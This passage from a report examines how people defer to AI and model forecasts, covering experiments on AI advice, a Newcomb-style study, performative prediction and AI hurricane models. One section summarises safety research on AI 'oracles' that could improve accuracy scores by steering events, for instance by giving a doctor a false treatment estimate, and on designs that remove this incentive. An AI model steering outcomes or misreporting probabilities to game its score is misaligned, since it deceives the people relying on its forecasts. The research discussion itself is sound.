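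In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment using wrong answers saved from the first one. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added a financial incentive for some participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, much as AI summaries now appear above search results.

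| How the advice appeared | Money at stake | Declined, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| On request, with reminders of any money at stake | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| On request, with reminders of any money at stake | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Automatically, with reminders of any money at stake | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
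| Automatically, with reminders of any money at stake | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Both percentages are shares of all six questions, and the remaining answers were wrong. In the first row, wrong answers rose from 55% without AI to 89% with it. About 16 points of this increase came from fewer "I don't know" answers, and 18 from fewer right answers. Some people must therefore have given up an answer they knew or would have guessed correctly.

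Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in the experiment in the first two rows. Without money at stake, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when people had access to the AI, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. With money at stake, confidence rose from 38 to 74.

These beliefs explain why so few people declined to answer when money was at stake. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering makes sense only for people who are more than 50% sure. People who were 74% sure had good reason to answer, but only 17% of their answers were correct. Based on the figures in the second row, they lost about 6 cents per question on average, while people without AI lost about 1 cent and anyone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing.

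Money helped somewhat. It led people to ask for advice slightly less often. In the first experiment that used money, they asked on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. In all three experiments, money raised the number of correct answers among people with AI. Reminding them of the payments before each question also made them decline to answer more often. The researchers found no evidence for their prediction that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on declining. Even with money and reminders, people with AI declined far less often than people without it.

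Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants did not know this and could reasonably have expected an AI to know about films. Some newer models the researchers checked were often right on five of the six questions. People should also say "I don't know" less often when they get good advice. It is worrying that invented answers had this effect and that people had no way to tell they were invented.

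The experiments did not include an accurate AI, so we don't know whether people would decline even less often with one. They also did not include advice from a person or a search engine, so a confident friend might have had a similar effect.

Forecasts could lead to similar losses. A shop owner who admits to not knowing how much stock will sell next winter may order in small batches and see how sales go. Given a precise sales forecast from a model, the same owner may place a single large order, which is harder to correct if the forecast is wrong.

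### What people miss by not making the forecast

People can also lose something when the model is right. Harford argues that making a forecast is often valuable for the thinking involved as well as for the final number. He compares it to writing an essay. Someone who asks a language model for an essay may get an excellent one, but they miss working out what they think as they draft and redraft. Similarly, a good scenario-planning exercise, in which people describe several possible futures, gets experts and decision makers to think about uncertainty together in a structured way.

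A nurse who forecasts tomorrow's patient numbers herself has to consider what drives them, such as the season, school holidays and recent infections. If a local school then closes unexpectedly, she knows which part of her forecast to change. A colleague who only read the model's number may not know whether it already accounts for the closure. Knowing what drives patient numbers would also help the nurse notice when a model's forecast looks wrong.

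Harford also cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Harford suggests this is because good forecasting requires an open mind. If he is right, people who get their forecasts from a model could miss this benefit even if the forecasts are excellent. But the finding is about tournament participants, not people who read an AI's forecasts instead.

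How much people lose by relying on a model's forecast depends on what they would otherwise have done. Most people who ask an AI about next year's interest rates would never have made their own forecast, so they lose little. An organisation loses more if its staff used to meet to discuss the coming year and it now buys a forecast instead. That loss is easy to overlook because the forecasts may well be more accurate than before. Whether professionals gradually lose their skills this way is a separate question that needs evidence from workplaces over longer periods.

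## Can a forecast change the behaviour it predicts?

A forecast about people can change their behaviour because they can hear it and act on it, whereas a storm takes the same path whether or not anyone forecasts it. A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people respond to it. For example, news that a bank will probably fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals can then make the bank fail. Other forecasts prevent the outcome they predict, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a traffic jam there. In both cases, the forecast's accuracy depends partly on how many people defer to it.

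### Giving up a sure dollar

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether people behave differently merely because they think an AI has predicted what they will do. Its four online experiments, with 1,305 participants in total, used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle.

The participant sees two boxes and can take both or only Box B. Box A always contains $1. Before choosing, the participant reads that an AI system has already predicted their choice. Box B contains $3 if the system predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. They learn the prediction only after choosing, and they read in the instructions that nothing they do now can change what is in the box.

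| | Box B contains $3 | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take both boxes** | $4 | $1 |
| **Take only Box B** | $3 | $0 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more, whatever Box B contains. The AI was also fictional, since no system predicted anyone's choice in any of the experiments.

In the first experiment, with 200 people, 41% of those who read about an AI took only Box B, compared with 26% of those who read that a random wheel had determined the contents. The gap was larger in the second experiment, with 601 people. About 15% took only Box B when a random generator had supposedly filled it, compared with 45% when an AI had. Some participants first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot, which ended by claiming to know what they would do next. The chat made no detectable difference, and 42% of these participants took only Box B.

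Everyone who takes only Box B loses $1. Across the two experiments, about 43% of people in the AI groups did this, so the average loss in those groups was about 43 cents per person. Naito and Shirado report this as 10.7% to 42.9% of earnings, because the most a person could earn was $4 if Box B was full and $1 if it was empty. Some people also gave up the dollar when the device was random, so the AI did not cause the whole loss.

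Predictions by human experts also have this effect. In the third experiment, 303 people read about three imaginary situations with no money at stake. In one, a job applicant has had an interview at a company that makes offers only to people it predicts will not interview elsewhere. The company has made its final decision but not announced it, and the applicant must accept or decline an interview with an equally attractive rival. Across the three situations, people gave up the extra option in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one and 36.6% when a human expert had.

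### Two ways to reason about the boxes

Philosophers disagree about whether to reason causally or evidentially about this choice. Someone who reasons causally considers only what the choice can bring about. The money is already in Box B or it is not, so they should take both boxes and collect the extra dollar. Someone who reasons evidentially treats the choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. Taking both boxes suggests that the AI predicted this and left Box B empty, while taking only Box B is a reason to expect $3. Naito and Shirado do not call taking only Box B irrational.

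But evidential reasoning recommends taking only Box B if the predictor is accurate enough, and not otherwise. Let p be the probability that the prediction matches the person's choice. The expected payoffs are then:

only Box B: 3p

both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

Taking only Box B pays more when 3p is greater than 4 − 3p, that is, when p is above 2/3. In the second experiment, after choosing but before seeing the result, participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, Box B alone is worth $1.86 and both boxes are worth $2.14, so a person with the average belief should take both boxes on either kind of reasoning.

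This average could hide large differences between people, but Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between the estimates of participants who took only Box B and those of participants who took both. If a third of participants had thought the AI was right 85% of the time and the rest had thought it was right half the time, the average would still have been about 62%, and evidential reasoning would have led that third to take only Box B. Their estimates should then have been much higher than those of the people who took both boxes.

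They suggest that the groups differed instead in how closely they linked their choice to the prediction. In their statistical model, the estimated tendency towards evidential reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.68 with the AI and 0.44 with the random generator. These estimates are very uncertain, and the model gives an 82.6% probability that the tendency was higher with the AI. The explanation is also incomplete, because a person who perfectly links their choice to the prediction but thinks the AI is 62% accurate should still take both boxes.

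### Did participants defer to the AI?

Participants never saw the prediction, so they could not adopt it as they might adopt a sales forecast. They could defer only to the idea that the AI knew what they would do, and some clearly did. One wrote that they would normally take the guaranteed reward, but had to "commit fully to Box B" because they assumed the AI was highly accurate.

Other participants tried to outwit the AI. One thought it had predicted they would take the guaranteed dollar, so they took only Box B. But under the rules, that prediction leaves Box B empty, so the participant gets nothing. Some people evidently misunderstood the game even though everyone had passed a comprehension check. That would also explain why 15–26% gave up the dollar when facing a random device. People who liked taking risks were more likely to take only Box B, perhaps because they saw it as a gamble on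 the larger prize.

Ignorance about AI is a less likely explanation, since people who knew more about AI were more likely to take only Box B. In the two experiments, mentioning an AI predictor changed the choices of roughly 15 to 30 people in every 100. The experiments can't show how many of them believed the AI had foreseen their choice and how many were playing a guessing game against it.

### A fixed prediction that became more accurate

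In the fourth experiment, 201 people played five rounds and learned the prediction and the result after each one. The AI always predicted that about half of them would take only Box B and that the rest would take both boxes. Although the prediction for each person never changed, the predictions matched 50.7% of choices in the first round and 59.2% in the last. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

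The increase came mainly from the group for whom the AI always predicted "both", where the share who took only Box B fell from about half to 30.6%. These people did not need faith in the AI to change their behaviour, because Box B was empty in every round. Anyone who took it alone earned nothing and could see that taking both would have earned $1. In the other group, Box B always contained $3, so people who took only that box had less reason to change. A random wheel that always left Box B empty might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not include one.

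Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy also stayed at about 58%, so growing trust is an unlikely cause. More probably, the prediction changed what was in the box and people adapted to that. Naito and Shirado point out that 30.6% is still double the share who took only Box B with the random generator in the second experiment, even though the AI had repeatedly been wrong about anyone who kept taking only Box B. Some deference may therefore have remained after the AI's wrong predictions, though this compares five rounds in one experiment with a single round in another.

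Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might wrongly conclude that the AI was learning to predict people's behaviour. The same mistake is possible wherever an organisation attaches rewards or penalties to a forecast.

### When a wrong forecast becomes right

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. One of its examples is a bank that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges more interest, which makes the loan harder to repay and a default more likely.

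Suppose that for a certain group of borrowers

default rate = 0.2 + 0.5 × forecast

The bank's first model learns from old records, made before the bank used forecasts to set interest rates, when 20% of these borrowers defaulted. The model therefore forecasts 0.2. The bank raises its interest rates accordingly, and 30% default. The forecast now seems too low, so the bank retrains the model on the new records and gets a forecast of 0.3. Interest rates rise again, and so on:

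| Version of the model | Forecast | Default rate that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3875 |
| After many more | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The gap between forecast and outcome halves each time. It closes when f = 0.2 + 0.5f, which gives f = 0.4. At this point the forecast is perfectly calibrated, so new records will never show an error, yet half of the defaults would not have happened without the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare such stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

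The 0.5 in the formula measures how strongly the forecast affects borrowers, which depends on how far the bank defers to it. If the bank ignored the forecast, this number would be 0 and the default rate would stay at 20%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, retraining settles at a stable point if the model's influence is small enough, which in a one-number example like this means below 1. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) showed that a suitable form of retraining can also settle when the influence is strong, provided the data contain a "stable signal", roughly a pattern that persists whatever the model predicts.

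Economists argued about this problem long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because people would react to any forecast with enough authority and so make it wrong. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered in 1954 that a forecaster can allow for the reaction, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount. The proof can be drawn in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal where the two are equal. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, its curve runs unbroken from the left edge to the right and must touch that diagonal, so at least one forecast will still be right after publication. The proof does not show that there is only one such forecast, or that any of them leads to a good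 outcome.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Predicting a traffic jam, by contrast, often makes it less likely. Suppose the chance of a jam on a road is 0.9 − 0.5 × forecast. Without a forecast, a jam is 90% likely. If an app announces this, enough drivers choose another route to cut the chance to 45%, and the forecast looks badly wrong. If the app then announces 45%, drivers come back and the chance rises to 67.5%. The forecast swings by less with each update until it settles at 60%, which matches the actual chance. If drivers reacted at least twice as strongly, the swings would never die out.

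A warning that proves wrong because people acted on it has succeeded. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about an AI that people ask to identify future risks so that they can prevent them. If a model forecasts that an epidemic will fill the hospitals, and the government responds in time to prevent this, the forecast gets a poor Brier score. People who judged warnings only by whether they came true would learn to ignore the most useful ones.

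### Could a reward for accuracy encourage steering?

If forecasts can change events, a forecaster can raise its accuracy score in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means finding out more about the world as it is, while steering means pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

AI safety researchers have studied this question mostly for hypothetical "oracles", powerful AI systems that only answer questions. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine one whose stock market predictions everybody trusts. If it predicts that prices will rise, people buy and prices rise. A predicted fall would also come true, because people would sell. Either prediction would be accurate, so requiring accuracy does not determine which one the oracle makes.

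*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for how the forecast affects the chance of a run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be exactly right once published. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09 (lower is better), so the score does not favour the one that leaves the bank fairly safe. A system can score even better by exaggerating. If it forecasts a run with certainty, the chance of a run is 94.6% and the expected score is 0.054, the lowest that any forecast can achieve.

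A reward for accuracy does not always favour self-fulfilling forecasts, however. In the loan example, the expected Brier score for a forecast f is

(0.2 + 0.5f)(1 − f)² + (0.8 − 0.5f)f² = 0.2 + 0.1f

The correct forecast of 0.4 scores 0.24, but a forecast of 0 gets a better score of 0.20. A system optimised only for its score would therefore forecast no defaults. This would keep interest rates low and hold defaults at 20%, which is good for borrowers, but the forecast would be false. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when forecasts affect outcomes, proper scoring rules like the Brier score do not always reward honesty. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest unless it is 0% or 100%.

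This does not mean that today's forecasting models steer events. Training a model on past elections does not reward it for influencing them, because its forecasts can't change the past. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) assume that a predictive model makes each forecast as accurate as it can and does not shape events to make later forecasts easier. That assumption would rule out long-term manipulation, but the bank-run problem can arise from a single forecast.

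*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a forecaster could come to steer events without anyone intending it. A system might compare possible answers and pick the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once its answers affect the future. Competition could also lead to steering, because customers who keep buying from whichever forecaster has the best record may favour systems whose forecasts happen to push events in the predicted direction. This last route requires no planning by the AI and becomes more likely as more people defer to forecasts. But the evidence for all of these routes consists of mathematics and toy simulations, not examples of working forecasters that steer events.

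### Removing the reward for steering

One proposal is to score a forecast only when nobody has read it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this design a "counterfactual oracle". A random process occasionally hides the AI's forecast from everyone, and an automatic system then waits for the real outcome and rewards the AI for accuracy. The rest of the time, people see the forecast but the AI gets no reward. The AI can therefore earn a reward only by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

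Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated forecasts that change what they predict, using a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could see a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were hidden, but its published forecasts remained wrong. If a company would have made a profit of 6 without a published forecast, the network would forecast 6, and publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would come true once published, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

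Whether this is a drawback depends on the question. An investor wants to know what the profit will be, but a government deciding whether to evacuate a town needs to know what will happen if it does nothing, which is what a counterfactual oracle predicts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* suggests asking what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast, and then what would happen if people took a particular action.

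The method works less well when there are several oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine two AI companies that each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will read its answer, but accounts for people reading the other's. The two could then arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast that neither would have made alone. This problem seems realistic, since the language models in Spiro's study made very similar errors. Hiding one model's forecast would change little if everyone could read nearly the same forecast from another.

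Suppose a doctor asks an AI how likely each of two treatments is to work and will choose the better one. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the AI reports them accurately, the doctor picks the 50% treatment and the AI's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it falsely puts that treatment's chance at 20%, the doctor picks the other one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the AI's expected score improves to 0.19. The doctor never tries the better treatment, so nobody discovers that the forecast was false. Hudson's proposal addresses this problem partly by using a second predictor.

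Hudson proposes giving two AIs the same questions and scoring each by how much it beats the other. An outcome that is easier to predict then gives neither an advantage. If one AI lies to a doctor about the better treatment, the other can gain by telling the truth, because the doctor will then choose that treatment and the lie will lower the liar's score. In toy experiments, this kind of training prevented manipulation and could remove it from models that had already learned it. The main proof assumes that both AIs know the true probabilities, which real forecasters never do.

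In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a model on a fixed set of data, with no reward or penalty for anything its forecasts cause. The model could still predict the effects of publishing a forecast. If several forecasts would each come true if published, a separate program would choose between them using explicit rules that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues have not built the complete system, and they acknowledge that it would be hard to tell from a model's answers whether its training met these conditions.

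In the bank-run example, someone would have to write a rule that prefers the 10% forecast to the 90% one, and few people would object to that. But if two election forecasts would each come true once published, a rule for choosing between them could affect who wins.

### Véliz's argument that predictions are bids for power

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks that choices of this kind are hidden in many ordinary predictions. *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), Martin Cohen's critical review in The Philosopher, quotes the main lesson of her book *Prophecy*: "Predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge." She starts from the claim that there are no facts about the future, because it does not exist yet. A prediction sounds like a description, but in *The best books on Prophecy*, an interview with Warburton, she says it is closer to a "veiled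 command". Someone who announces that there will soon be no jobs for computer scientists is in effect telling students not to study computer science. If a company that sells AI makes this prediction and enough students listen, the company may get the future it wants.

In the podcast conversation *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), Véliz's best example of a self-fulfilling forecast is hiring. An algorithm rates an applicant as unemployable. Other employers use much the same algorithm or data, so they reject the applicant too. The company can then point out that the person never found a job and present this as proof that the rating was accurate.

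This proof fails because it measures the wrong outcome. The company wanted to know whether the applicant would do the job well, but it has only shown that other employers agreed with it. It could find out by hiring a few applicants at random, whatever their scores, and comparing their work with everyone else's. The counterfactual oracle also tests forecasts in cases where nobody has acted on them. A bank could do the same by offering some borrowers an interest rate that ignores their forecast. Tests like these cost money, and an organisation that benefits from its forecasts has little reason to pay for them.

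The strongest objection to Véliz's argument is that it is too broad. Warburton, in *When tech bros predict the future boo loudly*, presents the argument sympathetically but notes that weather predictions do not cause rain. Cohen complains that it seems to condemn well-founded scientific predictions along with self-interested ones. He quotes Véliz's answer that even sincere predictions can create political currents that change the world.

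A forecast can change the behaviour it predicts, but that alone is not a reason for suspicion. A hurricane forecast can lead a million people to leave their homes, and it should. Calling every prediction that people act on a power move doesn't help anyone decide which predictions to follow. Predictions about people also don't always fulfil themselves; traffic forecasts, for example, often prevent the congestion they predict. The University of Oxford's *From Ancient Oracles to AI* nevertheless lists among the book's claims that predictions about people tend to be self-fulfilling.

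Véliz's suspicion is most justified when the organisation making a forecast also controls what happens to the person, as an employer or a lender does. A record of correct forecasts is then weak evidence of skill, because the organisation may have produced the outcomes itself. But giving up forecasts would not remove the organisation's power. A bank that stops predicting defaults still has to set an interest rate, and if it charges everyone the same, careful borrowers will pay for the defaults of others.

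## How do professionals use model forecasts at work?

Professionals differ widely in how they use model forecasts. Hurricane forecasters rely heavily on models but combine several and adjust the result. Judges make little use of the risk scores they receive, while doctors in experiments often give up a correct answer when AI suggests a wrong one.

Weather forecasting has the longest record of professionals using model forecasts, because forecasters have worked with computer models since the late 1950s. This record is also the easiest to judge, because a storm's actual path is known within days.

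### Snellman's warning

At a conference in January 1977, Leonard Snellman warned that many weather forecasters were no longer doing meteorology. He headed scientific services for the western region of the US National Weather Service. Forecasters there received the output of physics-based models, along with statistical forecasts known as MOS (model output statistics). MOS used patterns in past data to turn the models' output into local predictions, such as the chance of rain at a station.

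Snellman (1977) wrote in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* that a forecaster could come to work, accept the automated guidance, put it into words and go home. Many did, and he called the habit "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly.

Snellman credited computers with a dramatic improvement in forecasts after 1958, and he blamed incentives for forecasters' deference to computer guidance. Forecasters who departed from the guidance usually faced criticism when they were wrong and seldom got praise when they were right. Following it was therefore safer for them, even when the guidance was probably wrong.

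His evidence that forecasts were getting worse was weak. Forecasts for Chicago had become less accurate over six years and then recovered, but he admitted that this could have other causes.

The results of a programme his region started in December 1975 are more convincing. Every week, the region compared the Brier scores of each office's rain forecasts with those of MOS and ranked the offices by how much they had improved on MOS. That winter, the region's forecasters issued their best rain forecasts on record. For the later parts of the forecast, which ran to about 40 hours ahead, they also beat the guidance by more than ever. An easy winter can't fully explain this, since MOS was forecasting the same weather. But every office took part, so there was no comparison group, and Snellman partly credited San Francisco's satellite film loops for its first place.

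The region also compared forecasts for pilots at 16 stations from March to September 1976. When the cloud base fell below 1,000 feet, MOS had forecast it correctly 11% of the time and human forecasters 28%. For visibility under three miles, the figures were 13% and about a third. Yet the two sets of forecasts scored about equally under the Weather Service's standard method.

Snellman concluded that the scoring method missed what mattered to users. But if forecasters caught more of the dangerous weather and still only tied on score, they presumably lost points elsewhere, perhaps by predicting low cloud that never came. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much worse it is for a pilot to meet unexpected low cloud than to prepare for cloud that doesn't appear.

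### Two forecasters and the rare bad day

Harold Brooks, a researcher at the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, used an example to show how an average can hide the value a person adds. In 1993, MOS forecasts of the next day's high or low temperature were within 5°F of the actual temperature 85% of the time and within 10°F more than 98% of the time. Two forecasts a day make 730 a year, and in only about 14 of those could a person correct an error of more than 10°F.

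Brooks, in *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, imagined two forecasters who both know something about when MOS will fail:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the MOS forecast unchanged | When it is exactly right | When it is within 10°F |
| On all other occasions | Moves it 1°F in the right direction | Gives the exact temperature |
| Reduction in typical error | 17.4% | 11.1% |

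Forecaster A has the better score but no practical use, because hardly anyone would change their plans over one degree. Forecaster B prevents every large miss, such as an unexpected freeze during rush hour.

Typical error, calculated from squared errors as before, already gives large misses extra weight. Forecaster B reduces it to 0.889 of its former value, so the total squared error falls to 0.889², or 0.79, of its former value. The misses of more than 10°F therefore made up about 21% of the total squared error, although they were less than 2% of the forecasts. Small gains on nearly every other day still reduce the total by more than that.

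Both forecasters have knowledge that no real person has. Someone who tries to work like Forecaster B but misjudges which days are bad will replace good forecasts with worse ones. Brooks also points out that the models do best in simple weather, so a forecaster gets the least help on the days that matter most. He suggests scoring forecasters first on whether they can tell which days need a correction, and then on how well they do on those days.

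Brooks worried that poor measures could be self-fulfilling. If managers look only at average error, they may conclude that people add nothing and stop investing in them. He thought there was a significant chance that within 20 years people's only role in forecasting would be to present the forecasts. That has not happened, but his concern about scoring became widespread. Stuart, Market and colleagues report in *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* that a 2004 forum of up to 200 meteorologists generally agreed that average errors in temperature and rain forecasts probably hide what people contribute. The meteorologists wanted scoring to focus on high-impact weather and to reach forecasters almost immediately.

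### An AI model beats the official hurricane forecast

The US National Hurricane Center publishes detailed scores for its own forecasts and the models its forecasters consult. Every six hours during a storm, it issues an official forecast of the storm's position and strongest winds up to five days ahead. In 2025 it began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind.

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the average distance between the predicted and actual positions of storms in 2025. The table shows six of the eight lead times they scored, in nautical miles (one is about 1.85 km):

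| Time ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's model was more accurate at seven of eight lead times in the Atlantic and six of eight in the eastern Pacific. Cangialosi and colleagues describe its Atlantic advantage as slight, but its average error there was 18% smaller in three-day forecasts.

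One season is a small sample. The three-day Atlantic figures come from 103 forecasts of at most eleven storms, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share errors. But the model performed well again in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September, DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that it was still ahead in mid-October. The 2026 figures are preliminary, but good results in two consecutive seasons are hard to attribute to luck.

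In October 2026, Hurricane Isaias hit the Florida Panhandle. Conventional models had first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's had pointed to the Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

### Good on track, poor on strength

DeepMind's advantage is much smaller for a storm's strength (its intensity). In the Atlantic in 2025, its intensity errors were about the same as the official forecast's, and in the eastern Pacific the official forecast was better at every lead time.

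Another AI model shows how far the two abilities can come apart. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs an AI model that predicted tracks better than the official forecast in 2025 but showed no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Forecasters measure skill against a simple baseline that uses only past averages and the storm's recent behaviour:

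skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

For three-day Atlantic tracks, the average error was 293.5 nautical miles for the baseline and 81.4 for the official forecast. That gives the official forecast a skill of 72%, compared with 77% for DeepMind's. A skill of zero on intensity means that a forecaster would have done as well using only the baseline, without a weather model.

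Much of the problem came from how the European model was trained. It learned from a coarse reconstruction of past weather and was trained to minimise average error, so it tended to weaken hurricanes too quickly, an effect similar to the blurring described at the start of the report. DeepMind avoided the problem by adding records of past hurricanes' actual strength to its training data. In August 2026 the European Centre introduced a correction that cut intensity errors to about a third in tests on 2025 storms, but the correction did not yet cover the sets of forecasts that professionals prefer.

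Someone who saw only the European model's track record could easily have trusted its wind speeds too. That would have been dangerous, because the model made storms look weaker than they were.

The official forecasts have done best on rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (about 55 km/h) in 24 hours. Days of rapid intensification are Brooks's rare bad days, because a storm that looks moderate in the evening can be a major hurricane by the next. Cangialosi and colleagues scored the forecasts by dividing the number of correct predictions of rapid intensification by the number of times it was forecast, happened or both. Misses and false alarms both lower this score, and the many quiet days don't affect it. Over 2023–25, the official forecasts scored higher than the models they were compared with.

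The comparison is less informative about DeepMind's model, which arrived only in 2025. Local 10 reports that it was the best of the probability models at predicting rapid intensification two to three days ahead that year, but struggled at shorter range. Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in October 2025, is only one storm, but the official intensity forecasts for it beat all the models up to four days ahead, according to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was still a weak tropical storm, forecasters made an impressive prediction that it would reach Category 4, and it hit Jamaica as a Category 5.

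### Blending the models

The Center's forecasters rarely adopt a single model's forecast. They start from "consensus aids", which combine several models, sometimes giving more weight to those with better records and correcting for their known biases. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the Center's operations chief, Dan Brown, says some of these aids began including DeepMind's model in 2026. Specialists then decide which models best capture the storm. They also use live data from aircraft and satellites to work out the storm's current structure, which Brown says an algorithm does not do.

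Blending works best when the models make different errors. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett calls AI models a new and independent source of guidance for this reason. But they are only partly independent, because they were trained on weather reconstructions made with physics-based models, and DeepMind's model starts each forecast from the European Centre's analysis of the current weather. If this analysis puts a storm in the wrong place, several models may repeat the error, which forecasters can detect using aircraft measurements.

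A blend that included DeepMind's model did worse than the model alone, probably because forecasters gave the model too little weight, as the reasoning in the section on combining forecasts suggests. Giving it little weight was sensible in 2025, when the model had no operational record yet. It is harder to justify for 2026, though part of the gap in performance between the blend and the model is deliberate.

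Models can change their forecasts sharply from one run to the next, but the Center prefers to change its own gradually. Local 10 explains that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to do this, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a track that jumps every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error, but its track jumped around before settling on a shift to the east, while the official forecast moved east steadily. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, thought the official forecast had found the right track sooner, despite its larger average error.

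If a model's sudden shift turns out to be right, a forecaster who moves only part of the way to keep the forecast steady has delayed the warning. The Center could find out whether steadiness is worth that risk by comparing the decisions officials would have made with each version of the forecast. Average distances cannot show this.

Hogsett also says in the Q&A that the official forecast beats any individual model over many storms. In the Atlantic, this is true for the models with a full record from 2023 to 2025, but the Center's own 2025 track figures show that the official forecast no longer beats DeepMind's. The official forecast is still the better guide for someone deciding whether to evacuate, because it comes with flood and wind warnings that a track alone doesn't provide. An expert who only needs to know where the storm will go has good reason to look closely at DeepMind's forecast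 as well.

### Using a forecast without knowing the reasons

Hurricane experts are uneasy about models whose reasoning they can't inspect. In Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), Franklin called AI models "something like a black box to a forecaster". Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that meteorologists like to know why they are getting the right answer. Neither man works at the Center, but Hogsett, then its science officer, also said that forecasters needed to understand why a model had produced its result, and that a fuller answer was probably a few years away.

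Forecasters used the models anyway, after testing them. Their trust was based on the models' track record, which is enough while new storms resemble old ones. Knowing the reasons behind a forecast matters more when a storm is unusual. If forecasters know that a physics-based model handles a certain wind pattern badly, they can discount its forecast when that pattern appears, even if the model's average score is excellent.

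However, professionals don't always need to see inside a model to know when to distrust it. Experts couldn't explain any single forecast from the European AI, but they knew that the way it was trained made it underestimate hurricane intensity, so they could warn people about that error.

### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

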